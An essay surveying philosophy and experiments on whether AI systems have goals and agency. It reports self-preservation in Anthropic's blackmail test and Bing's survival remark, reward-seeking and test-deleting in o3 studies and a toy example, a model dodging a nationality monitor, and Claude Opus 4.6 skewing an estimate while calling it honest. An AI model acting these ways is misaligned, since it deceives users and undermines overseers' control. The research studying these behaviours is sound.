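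They are right about "bat" only for the first step of processing. Each later layer of the network recalculates the numbers for a word using the words around it, so "bat" in a sentence about caves soon has a different representation from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. They could reply that neither representation is a real concept of an animal. But they define an implicit intention as a connection from internal representations to behaviour, and we can only find out whether a network has such connections by examining it.

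Other philosophers think meaning doesn't require these intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe a student who learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable web page. She can still refer to the mathematician, because she picked the name up from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor.

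Whoever is right, the argument is about speaking, and a creature can pursue a goal without saying anything. Much of a coding agent's output goes to a computer rather than a person. The operating system's rules determine what a command does, so a command to delete a file deletes it. A model with no communicative intentions could still be using such commands to bring about an outcome.

Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, require more than intentions for agency. They are responding to the fear that an AI might cause disaster by taking a harmless request too far. They write that a chess engine can beat anyone without registering that a game is pointless, because its goal is fixed and every situation it faces is a legal position. People, by contrast, keep running into surprises. When a plan goes wrong often enough, we can ask whether we have hit a technical obstacle or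 whether the plan makes no sense. By working this out, we make the plan our own and become responsible for it in a way that we weren't while carrying out someone else's.

Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders" because a model continues whatever story its text has begun. The model can't experience the plot as absurd and step outside it, so it can't take responsibility for the plot. They think giving it a body or tools would not by itself change this. They conclude that an AI system that carries out a senseless plan has reached the limits of its intelligence rather than gone rogue.

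Yet coding agents do sometimes question their instructions. Suppose a company asks one to repair its login page, and the agent finds a note in the files that the company retired the page yesterday. If the agent reports this and asks whether to continue, it has done what a sensible employee would do. Archer and Suhendra could reply that the model is only extending one of the many stories about sensible employees in its training data. But if no behaviour could count as questioning a plan, then their claim is about what the system experiences and doesn't help us predict what it will do.

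They also concede that people often carry out other people's plans without thinking. A clerk who has never questioned the filing system still intends to file the letter. The ability to question a plan therefore seems necessary for making it one's own and being responsible for it, but not for having a goal. Pacherie (2026) makes the related point in *Agency* that philosophers of action have mostly taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult for them to explain simpler forms of agency.

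### Agency by degrees

Luciano Floridi requires much less of an agent. In Barandiaran and Almendros's summary, he requires only that it be capable of certain actions and perform them without outside control, and he describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros object that this definition is too broad, because not everything a system outputs is an action.

Other philosophers rate systems on several dimensions of agency instead of asking whether a system is an agent. Leonard Dung uses goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Crook uses eight dimensions. He rates the video recommender high for having parts that work together, fairly high for learning, and very low for having a body and for reflecting on its goals. John Symons and Syed Abumusab take a similar approach to chatbots in social roles,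 such as companions. They want researchers to study separate aspects of agency without assuming that all agency resembles an adult human's.

Crook uses his profiles to warn that people can overlook agents that are hard to deal with. People recognise agents largely by obvious signs such as a body and self-propelled movement, but what makes an agent hard to deal with can be much less visible, such as how quickly it learns and how flexibly it pursues a goal. A recommender has only the less visible features, so users may spend an evening with it without noticing that it is working against their plans. If Crook is right, people can attribute *too little* agency to software as well as too much, which critics of AI animism rarely mention.

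Someone who thinks life or understanding is essential to agency won't change their mind because of a profile, since a high score for flexibility can't make up for a missing requirement. The ratings are also rough, as Crook says of his own. But people who disagree about the word "agent" can often agree on a system's profile.

### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Jaeger and Crook agree that current AI doesn't maintain itself, that people set its objectives, and that it can run without supervision. Jaeger concludes that it has no agency, and Crook that it has some. They mostly disagree about what the word "agency" means, though this would matter if a law or contract used the word.

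Searle and Dennett disagreed about more than vocabulary, but no experiment could have settled their dispute. Even if they had watched the same coding agent and inspected its weights, Searle would still have said that its states weren't really about anything.

Researchers can investigate whether training by reward gives a network internal states that stand for an outcome and steer the network's behaviour towards that outcome, as Dretske's condition requires. If it doesn't, anyone who calls a coding agent an agent in Dretske's sense is wrong about how the system works.

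The table applies the main accounts to the four systems. Most of these writers discuss only one or two of the systems, so several entries are extrapolations.

| Requirement for agency | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chat model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes that aren't derived (Searle) | No | No | No | No |
| Self-maintenance and norms of its own (Barandiaran and colleagues; Jaeger) | No | No | No | No, though it is more the source of its own activity |
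| Learned states that guide action (Dretske; Butlin) | No | Only if it learned by playing | Possibly, after training by reward | Possibly, with a stronger case |
| Ability to question a plan and own it (Archer and Suhendra) | No | No | No | No |
| Capability and independence (Floridi) | Barely | Yes, within chess | Yes | Yes |
| No single requirement (Dung; Crook) | Very low on almost everything | High on goal-directedness, low on most of the rest | Flexible, but waits for prompts | Higher on planning and effects on the world |

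## Does training give a model a goal?

The arithmetic of training doesn't imply that a trained model wants reward, though one might expect it to. Dretske thought that learning from results could give an animal, and in principle a machine, its own reasons for what it does, and developers now routinely train models on results. A standard textbook also describes the reward as defining an agent's goal.

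### What the reward does

The simplest method of training by reward is the policy gradient. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and for a language model the actions are tokens. After the system has acted, the training program changes the weights:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

In the usual symbols, with θ for the weights, *a* for the action and *s* for the situation in which the system took it:

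Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly makes that action more likely. The learning rate, α, is a small number that keeps each step from being too large. The reward, R, scales the step, and a negative reward reverses its direction.

Suppose a toy coding agent has a single weight, θ. It deletes a failing test with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise repairs the code. At θ = 0 it does each half the time, and the gradient for deleting is 0.5. It deletes the test, the test suite passes, and the training program gives it a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1 (far larger than in practice), θ rises to 0.5, so next time the agent deletes the test with a probability of 62 per cent. A reward of 2 would have raised this to 73 per cent, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 50 per cent.

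The agent does not need to represent the reward for this calculation to work. The reward is computed after the agent has acted, and a separate program uses it to adjust the weights and then discards it. Developers can stop computing rewards when they release a model, and the model runs just as well.

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner concluded that reward is not, in general, what a trained system pursues. He imagined a machine that learns to pick up rubbish because a person presses a button whenever it puts some in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing came before it, which was probably about rubbish. The machine would learn to pursue button presses only if processing about the button had already been guiding its actions. Turner accepted that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward.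 Evolution similarly selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people make having as many as possible their main aim.

### Models that reason about their graders

Turner's argument works best for a system that starts training with no information about reward. A language model's pre-training data already includes text about reinforcement learning. If the model sometimes reasons about what will score well, and this leads to higher scores, the policy gradient will strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make the reward signal a model's main aim.

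A commenter in the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* objected that Turner had overlooked meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. Suppose engineers train a network on thousands of slot machines with different odds and show it what each pull pays. The most successful policy is to try several machines and stay with the one that pays best. A network that learns this policy will seek payouts on machines it has never seen.

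There is now evidence that some language models do reason about how their work will be graded. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI described how the company's o3 model changed during training meant only to make it more capable. On tests of alignment, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. It also reasoned more about grading and oversight in tasks where its total reasoning did not get longer. In one scenario it wrote that it had to decide what to answer "to maximize final reward". Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations with recent models.

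A sceptical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade*, replies that any capable language model will weigh hypotheses about where its input came from. If a task looks like a test, a good predictor should detect that, whatever goals it has, if any. When a model writes about reward, it may also be talking loosely about doing well.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used a test that doesn't rely on what a model writes about its reasons. They further trained two copies of an o3 checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost.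 They then gave both copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards completion | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is good evidence that training by reward made the model's behaviour depend more on what it had learned about the grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similarly selective effect. Late in training, o3 exploited hints about a "reward", "score" or "grade" more often than it had early on, but it didn't exploit hints about a "cost" or "loss".

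The checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested had no safety training, and the results don't show whether the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Turner's point about the equation still holds, because a reward is not by definition a goal. But training can evidently teach a model to pursue what it thinks a grader wants, and how often this happens is an empirical question.

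### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration that a system can learn something other than what its designers rewarded comes from the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

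They then put the coin in random places. The network still dodged and jumped its way to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, apparently because the coin was often on its route. A cruder baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may be due only to the trained network's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

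The designers had rewarded the right thing, but reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in training, so nothing favoured one over the other. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the network became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the network to find a coin anywhere.

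Langosco and colleagues say that the original network had learned the wrong goal. In unfamiliar levels, it kept its skill but used it to get to the wrong place. To find out which place, they made the wall at the end permeable. The network ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't heading for the wall.

This result could also mean that the network had no goal and had only learned a habit of moving right and jumping when something was in the way. Moving right was correct in nearly every training situation. If the network had been trying to reach a particular place, it would have stopped there, but it kept going.

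The wrong-goal reading is more convincing for another of their experiments, in which a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Paths in a maze double back, so it couldn't have got there just by heading up and to the right. Its behaviour was organised around reaching the corner by whatever route the walls allowed.

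In a third game, the network earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained on levels where keys were scarce. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect them all. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. This looks more like an automatic response to the sight of a key than a goal of having keys.

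Langosco and colleagues don't claim that any of their networks contained an objective and searched for ways to achieve it. They define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour, using the test that Orseau and colleagues devised for telling agents from devices, and they ran that test only on a small grid. They also found that examining the inside of a system can mislead people about its goal. Their training method used an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, with or without a coin there, while the actor ran on through the wall. An investigator who took the critic's estimates for the system's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour, because the critic only guides the actor's training.

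### One goal or many habits?

A sceptic could say that even the mouse had only a very large set of habits, one for each arrangement of walls. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, take roughly this view of AI systems in general, which they call goal reductionism. On this view, a model learns many tendencies that different situations trigger, and people may summarise them by naming a goal. The opposing view, goal realism, is that a goal is a distinct thing inside the system that explains its behaviour. Realists sometimes picture a "goal slot" and machinery that serves whatever goal is in it.

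Belrose and Pope criticize an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is that a great many possible goals would lead a model to scheme and only a few would make it sincerely helpful. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. Far more rules fit a set of 992 example sums but fail on new ones than fit the examples and get new sums right, yet networks trained on those examples do learn to add. Commenters on the essay, including the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, answered that a proper count gives simpler rules more weight, so it never implied that networks would fail at addition.

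Some machines have a goal slot. If a programmer reverses the sign of a chess engine's scoring function, the engine will use all its skill to lose. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce anything like this in a neural network. Engineers usually get better results by training a network as a whole than by joining separate parts. Machinery that could serve any goal would also have to store a lot of information irrelevant to the current one.

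They also argue that finding an objective inside a system wouldn't settle what the system's goal is. For example, a hospital program might generate many plans for an operation and choose the one that a second model rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With a very long list of plans, it would probably choose one that exploits an error in the second model's ratings, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating. It would be unlikely to produce a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits.

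Critics replied to the point about separate parts that evolution shaped animals as wholes and still gave them distinct organs. They also replied that reducing goals to something simpler doesn't have to mean reducing them to behaviour, because the simpler thing might be a mechanism in the network. A traffic jam is nothing more than cars, but it has a location and a cause, and the police can clear it.

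The two views suggest different experimental results, so the dispute isn't only about words. If a goal is one thing inside a network, a single change there should redirect the model's behaviour in many situations. If the goal only summarises a collection of habits, engineers would have to change the habits more or less one by one. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* points out that such experiments may be hard to interpret, because researchers must first decide what would count as a goal in a network's internal states. The answer may also differ between networks, or even between behaviours of the same network.

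### Playing a character

A further difficulty is that language models can write as almost any character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model as a simulator and a chatbot as a character the simulator plays. The character can have goals, just as Macbeth wants to be king, but they argue that the simulator has none.

They illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot hasn't picked anything and produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. (A model that writes private notes before answering could avoid this by recording its choice.) Similarly, the chatbot doesn't commit to one character at the start, and the conversation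 gradually narrows the possibilities.

This helps explain some alarming remarks. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. The training text is full of people and fictional robots who talk like this when threatened.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, applies the idea to finished products. It proposes that post-training selects and refines one character, called the Assistant. Some of its evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. The models also began to express a wish to harm people, but this didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. That makes sense if training changes what sort of character the model plays, because a programmer who secretly sabotages code is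 probably malicious, while one who does it on request is only following instructions. In 2025, OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly affected this kind of misbehaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

A character's goal may be a cliché. When someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal.

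The Assistant may not be the only thing in the system that has goals. The model might be like an operating system that runs the Assistant character and has no goals of its own. Or it might play the Assistant for reasons of its own, an idea that AI researchers often illustrate with a drawing of a monster in a friendly mask.

A fraud does the same harm to its victim whether the swindler is an agent or a character played by a model. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". The comparison with acting may even be too reassuring. An actor playing a murderer will put down the dagger if the fire alarm goes off, because the actor has goals outside the play. If the simulator has no goals, it has no such reason to drop the role.

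The distinction matters for predicting and preventing harm. If a coding agent deletes tests because the text so far reads like the work of a careless programmer, a new prompt may stop it. If reward training has changed the model's weights so that it tends to do what gets tests to pass, the agent may delete tests in every conversation and under every persona. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, which should improve the character but might do little about a goal that doesn't belong to any character. In both cases, the running system as a whole can still have a goal in the behavioural sense, even if that goal is also part of a performance.

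### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and warned that reinforcement learning might make the distinction between simulator and character less clear. Developers have since greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, especially for programming.

Pre-training corrects a model one token at a time, towards text that already exists. In reinforcement learning on a long task, the model might issue 200 commands before a program runs the tests and computes one reward. In the basic method, the update then covers every step:

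Δθ = α · R · Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over all the actions in the attempt, so useless steps in a successful attempt get the same credit as useful ones. This is one way a model could pick up pointless habits. But over many attempts, useful steps appear more often in the successful ones. A successful sequence of actions needn't resemble anything a person has written.

Training on long tasks particularly favours the ability to recover from mistakes. Suppose a task has 200 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt unless the model repairs it. A model that repairs none of its mistakes will succeed about 13 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). A model that repairs half of them will succeed about 37 per cent of the time (0.995²⁰⁰), so it earns the reward almost three times as often. Training therefore favours models that keep working towards an outcome when something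 goes wrong, as a system with a goal would. This is true whether the ability comes from one internal objective or from thousands of habits.

Belrose and Pope see less difference between the two kinds of training. They treat reinforcement learning as a form of imitation, with the reward determining which of its own attempts the model should imitate. Developers also often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Their description of the mathematics is fair, but after a model has imitated its own successes many times, its output can be very different from the human text it started with.

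According to a summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model*, longer and more intensive post-training might make AI systems less like personas. The OpenAI researchers' study of o3 gives this worry some support. As training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be overseeing or grading it. When it misbehaved in tests, the researchers found no sign that it was playing a villain. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *The persona selection model* predicted that more reinforcement learning would distort the existing character rather than replace it with another. That could describe o3 too, since an employee who comes to care mainly about performance reviews is a familiar type. But few such employees talk about watchers and scoreboards, and the less a model's reasoning resembles anything in its training text, the less its developers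 can predict its behavior by asking what kind of character it is playing.

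## What have experiments found about goals in language models?

Most experiments on goals in language models test how well a model pursues a goal written into its prompt. Fewer look for goals or preferences that the prompt doesn't specify, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, scored models on how much of their ability they use towards a given goal:

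goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and a model that measures blocks as well as this one does should average 17. If its towers average 16, it scores 0.5, because 16 is halfway between the two. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring skills allow.

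The blocks existed only as text. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error would be about 0.8 centimetres after one measurement and 0.2 after averaging sixteen. Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model could measure by having it estimate the height of a single block. Then they set tasks in which measuring was only the first step.

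All the models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Most then built worse towers than their skills allowed. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its towers worse.

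The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to reflect something about the model and not just about one puzzle. But every task involved blocks, the models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies. They also scored models only on the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might have stopped measuring early because of that training, not because it lacked any goal.

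### Does a goal survive a long task?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received news articles and emails arguing for the other goal, but no instruction to switch. The researchers compared how much of its budget the model put into shares that served its assigned goal with and without this pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent counts as a "goal drift" of 0.2.

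When the prompt only stated the goal, models told to maximise profits drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Adding a few sentences that called the assigned goal the "one and only goal" reduced drift in every model.

Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit test with an explicit prompt and found almost no drift in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and handed its records to a newer model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to bring the fund back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests.

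In another test, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 quarters and then rewrote its prompt to ask for low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Qwen3-235B was probably continuing whatever pattern it found in the text rather than showing commitment to a goal, because it had also adopted the habits of a weaker model whose records it inherited.

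So recent models can pursue an assigned goal steadily for a long time, and which goal they pursue depends heavily on the text in their context. This steadiness is useful to a company that wants its coding agent to keep working on a login bug, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent has goals that nobody assigned.

### What probes find inside

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, and also examined its network. The model had to move one step at a time through a grid with walls to reach a goal square. It chose worse moves on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference.

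Objects that only looked like goals distracted the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and got through. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. Its behaviour resembles that of the key-collecting network studied by Langosco and colleagues, except that nobody had trained this model to collect keys.

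The researchers used probes, small programs trained to read particular facts from the network's internal activity. Before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could identify what was in about 70 per cent of the squares. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls. After the reasoning, probes were worse at reading the map but better at reading the next move, with accuracy on the move rising from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Probes could detect longer plans only weakly, getting all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

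On average, 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal with a faulty picture of where things were. Some of these moves must have matched the map by luck, since on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal.

These probes found something like beliefs but not a desire, since a model trying to *avoid* the goal square would also need to represent where the square was. The researchers also didn't show that the recovered map guides behaviour. They replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, which is close to showing the model a different grid. Changing a single layer had no effect, so the study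 didn't find what goal realists might expect, one place in the network where an edit would redirect the model.

### Do models have preferences nobody gave them?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have value systems of their own. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

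P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The utilities predicted the models' choices well, and did so better for larger models. No set of utilities would predict the choices of a model that answered at random. The largest models almost never made circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

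Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this last result came from how the question was asked. When they had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again ranked some countries above others. When they added "no preference" as a middle option, it chose that for every pair. In a separate survey of five models, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

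This doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent. A prejudiced person might also tick "no preference" when a questionnaire offers it, and OpenAI would surely want its model to say that all lives are equal. To find out whether the ranking matters, we need to know what a model does when nobody is asking about its values.

### Preferences put to work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the utilities predicted further choices with 94 per cent accuracy. They then had the models enter an imaginary competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. If a model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in that model's choices, such as saving a certain number of lives in a particular country.

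Other language models judged the results without knowing what the prize had been. They preferred the work done for the high-ranking outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since asking them to try harder produced the better piece in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. They also did worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. The quality of their writing was therefore sensitive to consequences, but not to the rankings that had looked orderly in the questionnaire.

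Equal effort counts against treating these rankings as goals that drive behaviour in general, but it doesn't rule out a preference. A surgeon may like some patients more than others and still operate equally well on all of them.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues' *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) gave 20 models a choice of tasks and made them carry out the one they chose. Given a long and a short version of the same job, models were more likely to choose the short one if the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that a model choosing between such a question and an otherwise evenly matched one would pick the question with the unwelcome answer only about 14 per cent of the time. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable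 models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

Several models also strongly favoured whichever option came in a particular position, and the researchers had to correct for this. Models almost always chose "leisure" questions, which the researchers had built by working backwards from what models write when they can write anything. This may be simply because a model that tends to produce a certain kind of text is more likely to choose a prompt that leads to it. Whether that counts as a preference depends on how demanding a definition one uses.

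In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that models have preferences that affect their other work. They asked models to estimate, as accurately as possible, how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one example, the good cause would receive the money if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. In the summary of the model's reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Along the way, the model repeatedly described its answer as honest and unaffected by the bet.

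Here the model kept revising its answer until it reached a particular outcome, so it had a goal in the behavioural sense. The user had asked for accuracy, and nobody had told the model to help the good cause. Most of the models tested showed some bias of this kind, and Qwen models often said openly that they were aiming for the donation. Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between leisure activities for a user. Several tended to pick the ones they had rated highly in a separate conversation, even when they had a tool for choosing randomly.

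These results don't necessarily conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's. Developers train models to favour good causes and avoid harmful ones, and those leanings affected the models' work in both studies. Developers probably haven't trained models to value Japanese lives above American ones, and such rankings seem to have little effect outside the questionnaire. Khan and colleagues are probably right about the national rankings, while Mazeika and colleagues are right that models have some consistent leanings their users didn't ask for. The tedium result doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since developers often reward models for finishing tedious tasks.

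### Telling a goal from a belief

A model that says something false may know the truth and be trying to deceive someone, or it may have a good goal and believe what it says. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that this ambiguity makes it very hard to collect clear examples of AI deception. Researchers usually get a model to deceive by giving it a fictional scenario, but the scenario may change what the model believes, or the model may treat it as role-play.

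The paper compares this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to see whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably acting from habit.

A trained model presents the same puzzle. In one experiment the paper discusses, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitoring program penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to get around the monitor, or training might have left it with a reflex to write harsher summaries of some applicants. The paper recommends varying the situation, as one would with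 the dog. But to interpret the result, researchers also need to know what the model believes about the new situation, so they have to work out its beliefs and goals together.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on scheming models more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. They argued that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits in their animals, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They warned that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences, until he studied the video recordings and concluded that Nim was largely copying his teachers. AI researchers have a big advantage over Terrace, because they can run the same model thousands of times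 and change a single word of the prompt.

### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025, Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind. Models played Alex, an AI system that handled email at a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace Alex and was having an affair. In many runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. *The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026) gives the highest blackmail rates as 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 79 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

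Costa, a philosopher, argues that the experimenters wrote a story and the models finished it. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its researchers kept revising the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, and that they tried to imply that blackmail was the only way to protect the model's goals. Costa adds that the emails repeatedly depict betrayal: the executive is deceiving people, the company is abandoning its stated principles, and in one version colleagues question the executive's character while everyone who could stop the model's replacement is out of reach. A blackmail email fits this story very well.

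The essay draws on Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought grammar leads us to imagine a doer behind every deed. We say that lightning flashes, as if the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did. Costa thinks researchers make the same mistake when they report a "blackmail rate", which implies that someone chooses to blackmail. Costa thinks they should instead ask how probable a certain text is, given a certain story.

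Costa's other example is an Anthropic experiment in which a model called Claudius ran a small shop. Its prompt described it as the owner of the business and gave it a name and address. After about a month, it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody had designed the experiment to produce this. It shows that a model can keep playing its assigned role even when that means making claims that are obviously false of a computer program.

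Defenders of the blackmail test can reply that safety testers are supposed to provoke failures before they happen in real use. Engineers drive cars into walls to find out what happens in a crash, not how often drivers hit walls. A threat sent from a real email account also does harm even if the model is only playing a part.

Costa's alternative measure also differs less from Anthropic's than Costa suggests, because a blackmail rate is already the probability of a certain kind of text given a certain story. Everything a model writes can be described as text that fitted the context, including a correct repair to a login page. We still have to explain why one continuation fitted better than another, and a learned tendency to protect an assigned goal could be part of the explanation.

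Anthropic did vary the story, and models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but no conflict over goals, and also when they faced a conflict over goals but no threat of replacement. Costa points out that the second result is hard to explain by an instinct for self-preservation. It fits more easily with the view that the models were pursuing the goal in the prompt. But it also fits Costa's view, because both versions still lead the reader to expect a confrontation.

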